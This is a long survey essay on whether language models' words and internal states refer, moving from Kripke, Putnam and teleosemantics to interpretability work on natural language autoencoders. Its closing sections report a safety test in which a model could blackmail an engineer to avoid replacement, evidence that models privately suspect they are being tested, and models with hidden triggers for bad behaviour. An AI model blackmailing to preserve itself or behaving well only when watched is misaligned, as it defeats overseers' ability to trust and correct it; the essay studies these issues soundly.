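Many philosophers once thought that a name refers to whatever best fits the speaker's beliefs about its bearer. Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that people can refer to someone about whom they are badly wrong. Papic's thesis on theories of content, *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, repeats Kripke's example of someone whose only belief about Albert Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb. This person has a false belief about Einstein rather than a true one about whoever did invent the bomb.

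Kripke proposed that a name begins when somebody gives it to a thing, an act he called a baptism. Other people pick up the name from those who already use it and pass it on, in a chain that may run for centuries. Philosophers call this reference borrowing. A borrower need not know anything about the baptism, but Kripke did require that the borrower intend to use the name for the same thing as the person who supplied it. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark has performed a new baptism.

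Hilary Putnam applied a similar idea to words for substances in *The Meaning of 'Meaning'* (1975). He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. An English speaker and her counterpart on Twin Earth had the same beliefs about what they called "water", yet Putnam held that her word referred to H₂O and her counterpart's to XYZ. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that the chemists who later analysed water made a discovery about it and did not change the word's meaning, in reply to the objection that "water" came to mean H₂O only then.

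Putnam also thought that speakers defer to experts. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", they have still said something false, because their word "beech" refers to whatever the experts call a beech.

### When the chain or the baptism goes wrong

A chain of uses does not always preserve reference. Gareth Evans pointed out in 1973 that "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name to the island. He meant to use it as other people did, and so did everyone who learned it from him. The chain leads back to the mainland, but the name now refers to the island. Evans concluded that a name refers to the dominant source of the information its users associate with it, which for "Madagascar" is now the island. Kripke replied that people's present intention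 to talk about the island overrides the older link.

Kripke's repair depends on intentions, which a language model may not have. Evans's depends instead on where information comes from, and a model certainly absorbs information from its training text.

A baptism also leaves it partly unclear what is being named. Someone who points and says "I'll call that a tiger" is pointing at a tiger, a feline, a mammal and an animal, as well as at one individual, its front half and a brief stage of its life. The speaker is in contact with all of these at once, so a causal theory has to explain why the speaker names the animal as a tiger and not as a mammal. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin word for "as".

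Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny suggested that the speaker must also have a description in mind, such as "that kind of animal". But they recognised that the terms in the description need referents too, so some terms must get their referents without a description.

In 1984, Penelope Maddy proposed a solution that resembles interpretability research, because she looked for the answer in the speaker's brain. As Papic explains it, Maddy supposed that people develop groups of neurons, or cell assemblies, for the things they learn to recognise. Gold would activate a different assembly from yellow things in general or metal in general, so the active assembly would determine which of these the speaker was naming. But a horse in pitch darkness doesn't activate the assembly for horses, while a distant cow may. If the assembly determined what "horse" applies to, the word would apply to any cow that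 activated it and not to the horse in the dark.

Maddy responded by treating the assembly as a fallible detector of a natural kind, whose referent is the kind that appears in the best scientific explanation. This excludes the cow, but it relies on how the world divides into kinds rather than on anything a neuroscientist could measure in the assembly. Papic concludes that causal mechanisms alone do not single out one referent.

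The qua problem is mainly about baptisms, the acts that first attach names to things. A language model doesn't perform the baptism for "Paris", so if people have managed to name the city rather than one of its streets or one day of its history, the model only has to borrow the name from them.

### Whether a language model can borrow a name

Mandelkern and Linzen adapt an example from Putnam. Ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that spells "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student called Luke texts the same words. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which wrongly credited Peano with Gödel's proof. Luke has said something false about Peano, but the ants have not said anything. Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference by Luke's membership of a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Luke's knowledge does not explain it, since his only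 substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead.

A familiar argument against reference in a language model is that the form of a word does not determine what it refers to, and a model is given only form. They reply that training text also has a history, which connects each name to its bearer whether or not the model has access to it, just as Luke's word refers to Peano although he is mistaken about where it came from. On their view, whether a model's words refer depends on whether it belongs to the linguistic community. They think models look more like Luke than like the ants, but do not claim to have proved it.

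They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with other people is a text screen that responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to exchange messages on it. When Izzy writes that Peano proved a theorem, most people would say that he has referred to Peano. So a lack of sensory contact does not seem to prevent reference. A sceptic can accept this about Izzy and still deny it of a model, on the grounds that Izzy is a human being with wishes and intentions.

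Kripke also requires that a borrower intend to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen reject a demanding version of this condition, that the speaker must intend the name to apply to whoever fits their beliefs, because Luke's case is a counterexample. A weaker version requires only an implicit intention to conform to the community's use, which a small child might have. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have this intention.

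*The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey by Millière and Buckner (2026), describes several answers to the same worry, which Gary Ostertag has pressed. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention, because developers build models to continue the patterns in their training text, which keeps later uses of a word in line with earlier ones. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement of an intention and holds that mechanical repetition can pass reference on. Emma Borg thinks that a model's words can have meaning by deference to the human community, but that the model lacks the original intentionality it would need to be an agent.

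The name "Peano" on a photocopy refers to Peano, even though a photocopier repeats words mechanically, so the comparison with photocopiers doesn't show that Pepp's view allows too much. The comparison is a problem only for someone who concludes from the word's reference that the machine, or anything inside it, also refers. Mandelkern and Linzen explicitly separate what a word refers to from what a speaker refers to, and argue only about words.

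Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, begin with SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network whose only output is a number between 1 and 1,000. It produces this number from a mortgage applicant's financial and social media records. An applicant called Lucie gets 550, which the bank treats as a very poor credit score. Lucie asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. A diagram of the network is no help, because the same initial program could have learned to predict political affiliation or favourite films if it had been trained on different data. The training data explains more, because the developers used millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor, and adjusted the network until its scores came close to the assessors' scores.

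Cappelen and Dever hold that SmartCredit's outputs have their content because of this causal history. They also think existing theories of this kind are modelled too closely on humans, so they adapt the theories to systems that have not learned a language as people do. Mandelkern and Linzen see less need for adaptation, at least for language models, whose use is much more like ordinary conversation.

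### Form without meaning

The opposing view grew out of what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Suppose someone who speaks no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. They can look up one definition after another without ever reaching anything the characters stand for. Harnad thought that AI programs built from symbols and explicit rules were in the same position. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) restates the problem for networks that compute with vectors, since relating one vector to another doesn't explain how any of them comes to be about something.

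Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known version of this argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate, and argued that a system could not learn this relation from form alone. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands and learns the statistical patterns in their messages. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. The deception works until a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail here because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

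Language models now answer such questions quite well, so the octopus example is much weaker as a prediction about performance. Its point about meaning doesn't depend on that prediction, because an octopus with enough messages to study might give useful advice about bears without knowing what a bear is. But this point concerns what the octopus can learn, and as Mandelkern and Linzen note, a system's words could be related to the world in a way the system has not learned. The messages on the cable, for example, are about bears because of the people who sent them.

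Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy raised a different objection in 2024, arguing from an internalist position that Mandelkern and Linzen start from the wrong account of reference. Internalists about language, following Noam Chomsky, generally hold that words are instructions for forming concepts, and that referring is something people do with words in particular circumstances. Chomsky's example was London, which people might want to destroy and rebuild a hundred miles away because it is ugly and polluted. They would be thinking of London as buildings, as air and as something that could survive the loss of both. He doubted that any single object in the world has all these features, and so doubted that the word "London" has a fixed relation to one.

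If Chomsky is right, it is a mistake to ask whether a model's word "Paris" inherits the city as its referent, because the human word never had that kind of referent. An externalist can answer that cities are complicated, vague things that include buildings and air and can outlast both. The choice between these views depends on what a theory of language should explain. Chomsky wanted to explain a capacity of the human mind, while Kripke wanted to explain when a sentence such as "Peano was Italian" is true.

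Another way to avoid the dispute is to find meaning in the relations between concepts. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear referent in the world, and that a model can learn their roles from text. These roles may well explain how a model uses such words, but they are less useful for explaining reference, since two words could have the same role among other words and refer to different things, as "water" on Earth and "water" on Twin Earth do.

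### Names that a model coins

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raised a problem for borrowing that does not depend on Chomsky's view. They started from what they called bibliotechnism, the view that a language model is a cultural technology, somewhat like a library, and that its outputs have meaning only because they derive from meaningful human text. The problem is that models also seem able to introduce new names. Millière and Buckner give the case of a model that draws a picture with typed characters and names one of its parts. No human has used the name for that part before, so the model cannot have borrowed it from anyone.

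Lederman and Mahowald suggest that models may have the necessary intentions, in the sense that attributing beliefs and intentions to them is the most workable way to explain what they do. Pepp suggests a more basic capacity to have a particular object in mind, which might not require beliefs.

A new name may also get its reference more simply, from old words. If the model writes "call the cat's left ear Flurb", the borrowed words "the cat's left ear" may be enough to pick out the ear, and "Flurb" would then need only some connection to them. This explanation doesn't work if the model starts using the name without ever explaining it. In that case, facts about what the model computes at run time could matter a good deal, because the name has no earlier history to settle what it refers to.

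### From output words to internal states

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that the word "Paris" in a model's output refers to the French capital, the Paris state may refer to something else. On their view, the word's reference comes from the training text, so the word would refer to the city whether the state that led to it tracked the city, the string "Paris" or associations with France.

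Reference could still pass easily to some internal states. A computer file that contains the letters of "Peano" in binary code arguably contains a name of Peano, since the code is just another way of writing it. Similarly, an early activation that merely records the token "Paris" might share its reference. But researchers are usually more interested in states that don't correspond to any single word. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, was also active on pictures. Kripke's chain links speakers who adopt each other's words, and speakers don't adopt activations from each other to refer to things.

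Using words to explain what internal states mean also reverses the usual order. Coelho Mollo and Millière, like most philosophers of cognitive science, think public words are meaningful because of the beliefs, intentions and concepts of the people who use them. On the borrowing account, a model's words already have their meaning, and the internal state is at best an intermediate step. In Cappelen and Dever's story, Lucie raises a related worry when she points to the output of one neuron in the middle of the network, 13,483, and asks what it means. The bank tells her that only the network as a whole says anything about her credit.

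Rhee tries to connect the two levels. He accepts that training text carries a history of reference, but thinks that the usual talk of words "hooking onto" things leaves out how a model uses what it has inherited. On his account, reference depends on a referential profile, which includes the descriptions, inferences, social uses and corrections that let speakers converge on the same thing. People judge that someone else is referring to Paris by whether that person can tell the city from Paris, Texas, accept a correction and carry on the conversation, since they cannot inspect the person's mind. Training turns the linguistic traces of such practices into numerical relations, which attention and other operations then use depending on the context.

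This plausibly describes how a model could keep the French and Texan uses of "Paris" apart. But the numerical part of a profile would be exactly the same in a model trained on the novelists' stories about an invented city. Rhee says that a model's grounding still comes from human dealings with the world, and he claims only derivative reference for models. So the profile may explain how a model uses an inherited referent, but we still need history to explain which referent it inherited.

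### Teleosemantics

Teleosemantics applies directly to internal states. Suppose flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain, but a bee occasionally causes it too. Natural selection preserved the mechanism that produces this state because it helped the frog's ancestors catch flies. If the mechanism's function is to detect flies, then the state means "fly" and not "fly or bee", and the frog is mistaken when a bee causes it. The theory explains the standard that Stampe needed for his tree rings and could not get from causes alone.

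Landau and Keren trace the classical version to Ruth Millikan, whose book on the subject appeared in 1984. Her version emphasises the parts of a system that use a state. In a case that Dretske made famous, bacteria have tiny internal magnets that, in the northern hemisphere, pull them towards magnetic north. That direction is also downwards, away from water whose oxygen would kill them. It is hard to tell from the causes whether a magnet's direction represents magnetic north or safe water. Millikan looked at what has to be true for the swimming to help the bacteria. They need water without oxygen, and magnetic north does nothing for them, so she took the direction to represent safe water.

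In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske gives learning the role that evolution has in the frog's case. A jay that eats a monarch butterfly gets sick and afterwards avoids monarchs. Some state of the jay's brain already indicated monarchs, and because it did, getting sick gave that state control over the jay's behavior. The state thereby acquired the function of indicating monarchs. If a harmless lookalike later triggers the state, the jay misrepresents it as a monarch. This account doesn't need a teacher with intentions, a requirement that weakened Dretske's earlier appeal to a learning period.

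Neither example rules out every rival interpretation. The state in the jay's brain could mean "monarch", "butterfly that will make me sick" or "orange and black wings", since all three were present on the occasion that mattered. Philosophers who accept teleosemantics disagree about how to choose. Millikan would ask which condition explains why avoidance benefits the jay, and would probably choose "butterfly that will make me sick". Others consider what the jay's senses can respond to, and choose "orange and black wings".

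Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) moves further from biology by allowing functions to come from learning, design or a history in which feedback stabilised successful behaviour, so an artificial network can have them. Millière and Buckner conclude that interpretability researchers need a theory of what a network's internal state has the function of representing, because probes and interventions do not show what would count as an error.

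Such a theory makes experiments more useful. In Millière and Buckner's example, the theory gives a state the function of recording whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The model gets a sentence with a singular subject and wrongly predicts a plural verb. Researchers use a probe to check whether the state was set to "plural". If it was, they change it to "singular", leave the other information alone, and see whether the model now predicts the right verb. If it does, that would be good, though not conclusive, evidence that a misrepresentation caused the error.

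*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* raises a more basic doubt about this approach. It asks how a system first comes to have states that represent something, and argues that teleosemantics and its main rivals rely at some step on concepts that apply only to systems that already represent. Dretske's learning period is one example, because a system can acquire the function of responding to an indicator only if it already has a suitable causal organisation.

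The charge does not seem decisive against teleosemantics. A frog's ancestors did need nerves and a tongue before natural selection could give any state the function of detecting flies, but having nerves and a tongue does not amount to representing something. It is harder for language models to meet the paper's condition that a system's own organisation, and not only an outside observer, must recognise failures. During training, a separate program compares the model's predictions with the text and calculates the error. It is unclear whether that program is part of the system, and it is usually gone after training.

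### What next-token prediction selects for

During the first stage of training, a model gets a piece of text and assigns a probability p to the token that comes next. The training program calculates a loss of −log p, which is lower when p is higher, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The Paris state exists because it, or something close to it, improved such predictions. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the model's proximate function. They accept that this function concerns only text, so it cannot by itself give a state the function of representing the world.

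A simple calculation shows what the loss rewards when text and world disagree. Suppose that the training text completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" in 70 per cent of cases and "Canberra" in the other 30. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of p and "Canberra" the remainder, its average loss is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

This is lowest when 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model towards "Sydney" even though the capital is Canberra, and a model that always answered correctly would score worse. The push would have the same direction and size whatever the capital was.

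A defender of world-directed functions can say that a state may still track the world as a means of predicting text. Similarly, the heart circulates blood by contracting, and contracting is also one of its functions. Someone hired to predict the weather report in the next day's newspaper would do well to keep track of the weather, even if their pay depended only on matching the report. Most people who write about Australia get its capital and much else right because they learned it, directly or indirectly, from Australia. A single state for Paris helps with so many different passages because they all describe the same city.

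This is probably the best argument that next-token prediction can select for reference to the world. But the person predicting the weather report can look out of the window, which the model cannot do. One can also explain why the Paris state is useful by saying that passages of a certain kind resemble one another, without mentioning why they do. If the novelists had been consistent about their invented city, a state for it would have been just as useful. Whether the state's function involves the real city depends on how far back an explanation of success has to go, which is the distality problem again. Patrick Butlin, whom Millière and Buckner cite, doubts that next-token prediction is suited to giving states functions that involve the world.

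Millière and Buckner also warn against inferring from the training objective that a model does nothing except predict tokens, which they call the redescription fallacy. Evolution selects for reproduction, but it does not follow that an eye does nothing except reproduce. Their warning is a reason not to dismiss what models can do, but it does not settle whether training kept a state because it made predictions accurate or because it tracked a city.

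### Human feedback as a source of functions

Coelho Mollo and Millière think later training can supply what next-token prediction lacks. They distinguish referential grounding, which connects a representation to a thing in the world, from four other kinds of grounding, which connect a word to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to the understanding speakers share in conversation, or to a store of knowledge. Each of these four connects the word to something that itself needs a connection to the world.

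In their thought experiment about sensory input, an implant called the sensorigraph records everything its wearer sees, hears and does. Researchers train a network, the S-model, on recordings from millions of people until it can predict how any recording will continue. The S-model has a far richer source of data than a language model, but it still learns to predict records that people made through their own dealings with the world. So, on their view, adding images or sounds to a model's training does not automatically ground its states. Nor is sensory data necessary for grounding, because people learn about many things only from others. Most people, for example, have had no contact with enriched uranium but can still think about it.

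According to Rhee's summary of the 2026 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, to refer to a thing, an internal state must have the right causal and informational relations to it, and selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Text provides the causal relations, through the people who wrote it. For the function, Coelho Mollo and Millière point mainly to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Workers rank several of a model's answers to the same question by standards that usually include truthfulness. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted rankings. If an answer does better because it matches the facts, training gives the model the function of producing true statements, and an untrue statement counts as a failure. The model can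 have this function without being very accurate, just as a rabbit's alarm can have the function of detecting predators even if most alarms are false.

Coelho Mollo and Millière make a weaker claim about in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt without any change to its parameters. Researchers have given a model the numerical screen codes for a few colour words and then asked it for the codes of other colours. Because its answers can be right or wrong about colours, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the model may acquire a world-directed function for the length of that prompt.

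One objection to the argument from feedback is that workers reward what they believe. If most of them think that Sydney is the capital, "Sydney" gets the higher ranking, and the earlier calculation applies again with rankings in place of text. The function might therefore be to produce answers that people rank highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that the developers told the workers to reward truth, so a highly ranked false answer is a failure of the procedure. But then the developers' intentions determine what the training was for, much as a maker's intentions determine what a voltmeter is for. That may be acceptable for an artefact, but it would not give the model content independent of what people think about it, which was the aim of the argument.

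Workers can check some answers, and this weakens the objection. A worker who looks up the capital lets the facts influence the ranking, and over many questions the best explanation of the rankings may well mention the facts. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models have since become more multimodal and are more often part of systems that use tools. If training rewarded a model only when a rail booking succeeded, opinions about the booking would matter much less. The states' function would then involve the booking system, though perhaps still not the destination city.

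Even if the model's answers have the function of being true, that function may not extend to the Paris state, which existed before anybody gave feedback and may have changed very little since. The state could still have acquired a function later if training preserved it for a new reason, just as feathers probably first helped to keep animals warm and selection later kept them for flight. But this would mean, oddly, that the state began to refer to Paris at some point during the later training without any noticeable change in what activates it or what it does.

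Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that referential grounding is what matters here, but holds that Coelho Mollo and Millière have not solved the problem.

### Identical models with different histories

The novelists' model made it possible for two networks to match in every measurable way and still differ in their relation to Paris. Twin Earth makes the argument more precise. Suppose that Twin Earth has a city, Twin Paris, which its inhabitants call "Paris", and that their texts about it are exactly the same as Earth's texts about Paris. A city works better here than water, because with water the two planets' modern chemistry texts would have to differ. Developers on each planet train a model by the same procedure, with the same random starting values and order of documents, and workers on each planet give the same feedback. The two models end up with identical parameters.

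A third model has the same parameters by chance, because someone filled a file with random bits that happened to match the other two. For a model with eight billion parameters of 16 bits each, the odds against this are 2 to the power of 128 billion to one, so it will not happen, though it is possible in principle. It resembles a case Donald Davidson described in 1987, in which lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. The duplicate, which Davidson called Swampman, behaves just like the man but has no past.

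The models can be exact duplicates, unlike Putnam's human twins, who could not be because a human body is mostly water. As with the novelists' model, every experiment on the models' activations would give the same result for all three.

The theories give the following referents for the word "Paris" or the Paris state.

| Theory | Earth model | Twin Earth model | Chance model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-historical theory (output word) | Paris | Twin Paris | Nothing |
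| Teleosemantics, if training selects for tracking cities | Paris | Twin Paris | Nothing |
| Teleosemantics, if training selects only for predicting text | Text of a certain kind | Text of the same kind | Nothing |
| Internalism | No difference in content | No difference in content | No difference in content |

If any of the first three rows is right, run-time facts do not constitute reference, because all three models share them. If either of the first two rows is right, the difference between Paris and Twin Paris must come from how the texts came to exist, because the training runs on Earth and Twin Earth are also exactly alike.

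The relevant history includes copying as well as training. A downloaded copy of the Earth model has the right history, so its states presumably keep their content. The chance model's file lacks that history but contains the same bits, so nobody could tell the two files apart by examining them.

A model's isolation also ends when people start to use it. A visitor from Earth might ask the Twin Earth model about Paris, using a name with an Earth history. Luke needed only one sentence to borrow "Peano", so by that standard the model's reply may be about the visitor's Paris. Even the chance model might borrow names from its users, but this may not settle what its internal states represent. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled representations at first but thinks he would acquire them as he learned from feedback. A model whose parameters stay fixed does not learn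 from one conversation to the next, so it would need further training or the temporary learning that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe.

### Why an internalist rejects the verdict

Many people find it hard to believe that the chance model's states are about nothing. It can explain how to get from the Louvre to the Gare de Lyon, correct a user who puts Paris in Belgium and answer every other question exactly as the Earth model does. An internalist argues that content is supposed to explain what a system does, and since the three models would do the same things in all circumstances, a difference in content would explain nothing. Science normally treats systems with the same causal powers as the same kind of system. A chemist, for example, doesn't need to know where a molecule came from to predict how it will react.

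Internalists can accept that the words connect with different cities. They can say that the models share a narrow content, roughly the state's role in the model, and that the surroundings add a referent. On this view, the Earth and Twin Earth models are like two people who both think "I am hungry". The two thoughts have the same role and lead to the same behaviour, but each is about a different person.

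Externalists answer that some explanations concern whether a model is right, as well as how it behaves. Suppose that Paris elects a new mayor and Twin Paris does not, and both models still give the old mayor's name. It seems natural to say that the Earth model is now wrong and its twin is still right, though nothing inside either model explains this difference. An auditor who wants to know whether a model holds false information needs to distinguish the two cases. The internalist can reply that the auditor cares whether people who read the answer will end up with false beliefs, and that the readers' own words and city are enough to determine that.

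The reply works for output words because readers interpret them. Nobody ordinarily reads the Paris state, so the disagreement about it is harder to avoid. Someone who thinks the state's role is all there is to its content can accept the causal facts as complete, but must give up the claim that the state refers to Paris and not to Twin Paris. Anyone who thinks the state itself can be true or false of a particular city has to rely on something besides its role.

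### Tracing a state back to documents

Researchers can recover part of a model's history with training-data attribution. One method, influence functions, estimates how a model's answer would have changed if a document had counted for slightly more in training. For a document z and an answer q, the estimate is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where L is the loss, ∇L shows how the loss would change with each parameter, and H describes the curvature of the training loss around the final parameters. A large positive score means that more weight on the document would have made the answer more likely. H is far too big to calculate exactly for a large model, so researchers approximate it. In principle, they could also put the strength of the Paris state in place of the loss on the answer, and ask which documents did most to shape the state.

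Such scores could help with a case like Madagascar. Evans thought a name refers to the dominant source of the information associated with it. If the documents with the most influence on a "Paris" state were nearly all about Paris, Texas, that would be a reason to think the state is more about the Texan city, even if researchers had named it after the French one. The scores would help less if thousands of documents each contributed a little, as they probably do for a famous city.

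An influence score also differs from a link in Kripke's chain, because it measures the effect of a small change in training, while the chain consists of people who learned a name from one another. A rare, oddly worded document may strongly influence a state but have no importance in the history of the name. For the Earth and Twin Earth models, every document would have exactly the same score on both planets, so the scores could not be used to determine whether a state refers to Paris or Twin Paris.

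## Turning activations into words: labels, read-outs and self-reports

Influence scores can identify documents that shaped a Paris state, but someone still has to say what the state is about. Researchers label a feature based on the passages that activate it most. They have also trained models to describe a single activation in English and asked models to report on their own activations.

### From an activation to a description and back

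In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) combined two adapted copies of a language model into a natural language autoencoder (NLA). One copy, the verbalizer, describes an activation in English. The other, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from that description alone.

1. The researchers run the original model on a text and store the activation vector h at one token, usually about two thirds of the way up the layers.
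2. They put h into a fixed prompt, in the place of a word's starting vector, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages about it.
3. The reconstructor, which is cut off after the layer that h came from, reads those passages and produces a guess, ĥ.
4. The researchers compute the error ‖h − ĥ‖². Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that keep it small.

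Anthropic's announcement, *Natural language autoencoders*, explains that the design is indirect because nobody knows what an activation encodes. Researchers therefore can't check a description directly, but they can test whether the activation can be reconstructed from it.

The reconstruction error can be low even if the description is false or unreadable. In some early runs, the verbalizer produced garbled text while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of a passage. They also penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from the style of those summaries.

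They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstructions) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries, and 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished NLAs for three Claude models. The descriptions also became more informative, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

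### Editing a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in that description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor, R, and took the difference:

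Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added enough of Δ to the model's activation at the line break, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. They reported a success rate of roughly 50 per cent, and some of the successes were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction did not change what Opus 4.6 wrote.

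The edit is good evidence that the description picked out something that affects the next line, but weaker evidence about what that thing represents. A rhyme depends on the word "rabbit" and the story about the carrot depends on the animal, and the edit changed both. The edited description included "house" only as a substitute for "habit", yet the line ended in "house" about as often as in "mouse", so Δ may simply have made words that the researchers had typed in more likely.

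A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. The researchers then edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised. Steering with the difference made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. The researchers took this as evidence that the description had captured the model's belief about the reward, though they warn that the model's behaviour in this set-up is brittle.

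Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the state affects the choice of number. But the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition to give a certain kind of answer, and each of these would respond to the steering in the same way.

### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld object mainly to using reconstruction as a test of descriptions. Suppose a verbalizer writes that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. The score would then stay the same if someone deleted the second clause or replaced it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. They compare the description to a witness who helps the police pick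 out a suspect but may be wrong about what the suspect did.

This is, as they note, a limiting case. In practice the second clause would usually shift the reconstruction a little, and changing "rewarded" to "penalised" shifted it enough to change the model's answers. Šekrst and Geld reply that a clause raises the score if it brings the reconstruction closer to the original vector, whether or not the clause is true.

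Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time. Deleting a true claim about the input text hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text hurt more than deleting an unrelated false one. So the reconstruction score is at least somewhat sensitive to truth, but the second result is what we would expect if the score measured closeness to the topic.

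*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the objection on an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, by using the reconstructor to measure which description best matched an activation. The activation's own description beat descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat copies with one claim changed, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", only 60.2 per cent of the time in a sample of 35. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so this result is hard to distinguish from chance. The test also assumes that the unaltered descriptions were true. If many were false, we would expect the reconstructor to favour them less often.

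In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) altered 1,517 specific claims and found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2 per cent of them. The real share is probably higher, because in a control the method succeeded only 28 per cent of the time in recovering a topic known to be in the activation.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an NLA whose first stage of training used deliberately false summaries written by Claude. Although 99.3 per cent of the finished NLA's claims were implausible given the text, it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that began with ordinary summaries. Its descriptions were still roughly on topic and tended to quote the last word of the passage correctly, which seems to explain much of its score. An NLA whose initial summaries contained only the paragraph about the last word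 reached 0.67.

These were small NLAs, and Anthropic's for Opus 4.6 was more accurate. According to the same post, 64 per cent of its claims about themes and 24 per cent of its claims about details were plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and confirming anything important by another method. They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues repeated the training on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than three quarters of the claims. Another model could still use the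 descriptions to answer classification questions about the text with 79 to 86 per cent accuracy.

A claim about an activation may be true even if the text does not support it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned a Russian-speaking user before anything in the prompt suggested one. A judge comparing the description with the prompt would have marked this claim as unsupported, but it led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English and left the responses in the original language. These examples explain why the model connected such prompts with Russian. They do not settle whether the activation represented a Russian-speaking user or a coming reply in Russian, since they would encourage both.

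Descriptions can also leave things out. In an artificial task where Dingeto knew what each text contained, probes could recover certain facts from the activations 55 to 72 per cent of the time, but the verbalizer's descriptions stated them correctly only 15 to 26 per cent of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some states are "unverbalizable". A model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger, even if other methods could detect it. If so, a description that omits a topic is poor evidence that the model does not represent it.

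### Does the model believe that it is being tested?

Developers want to know whether a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that the engineer who is about to replace it is having an affair, and it could use this to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to do so and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

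Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe what the model believed, so they changed conditions that ought to affect the belief. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any indicated a test.

- **Tests and ordinary use.** They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work.
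- **Steering.** They made a steering vector from a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt. Adding it raised the share of flagged transcripts in all six evaluations that they tried, and subtracting it lowered the share.
- **Realistic rewriting.** They had Claude make the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in each, though several of the differences were within the noise.

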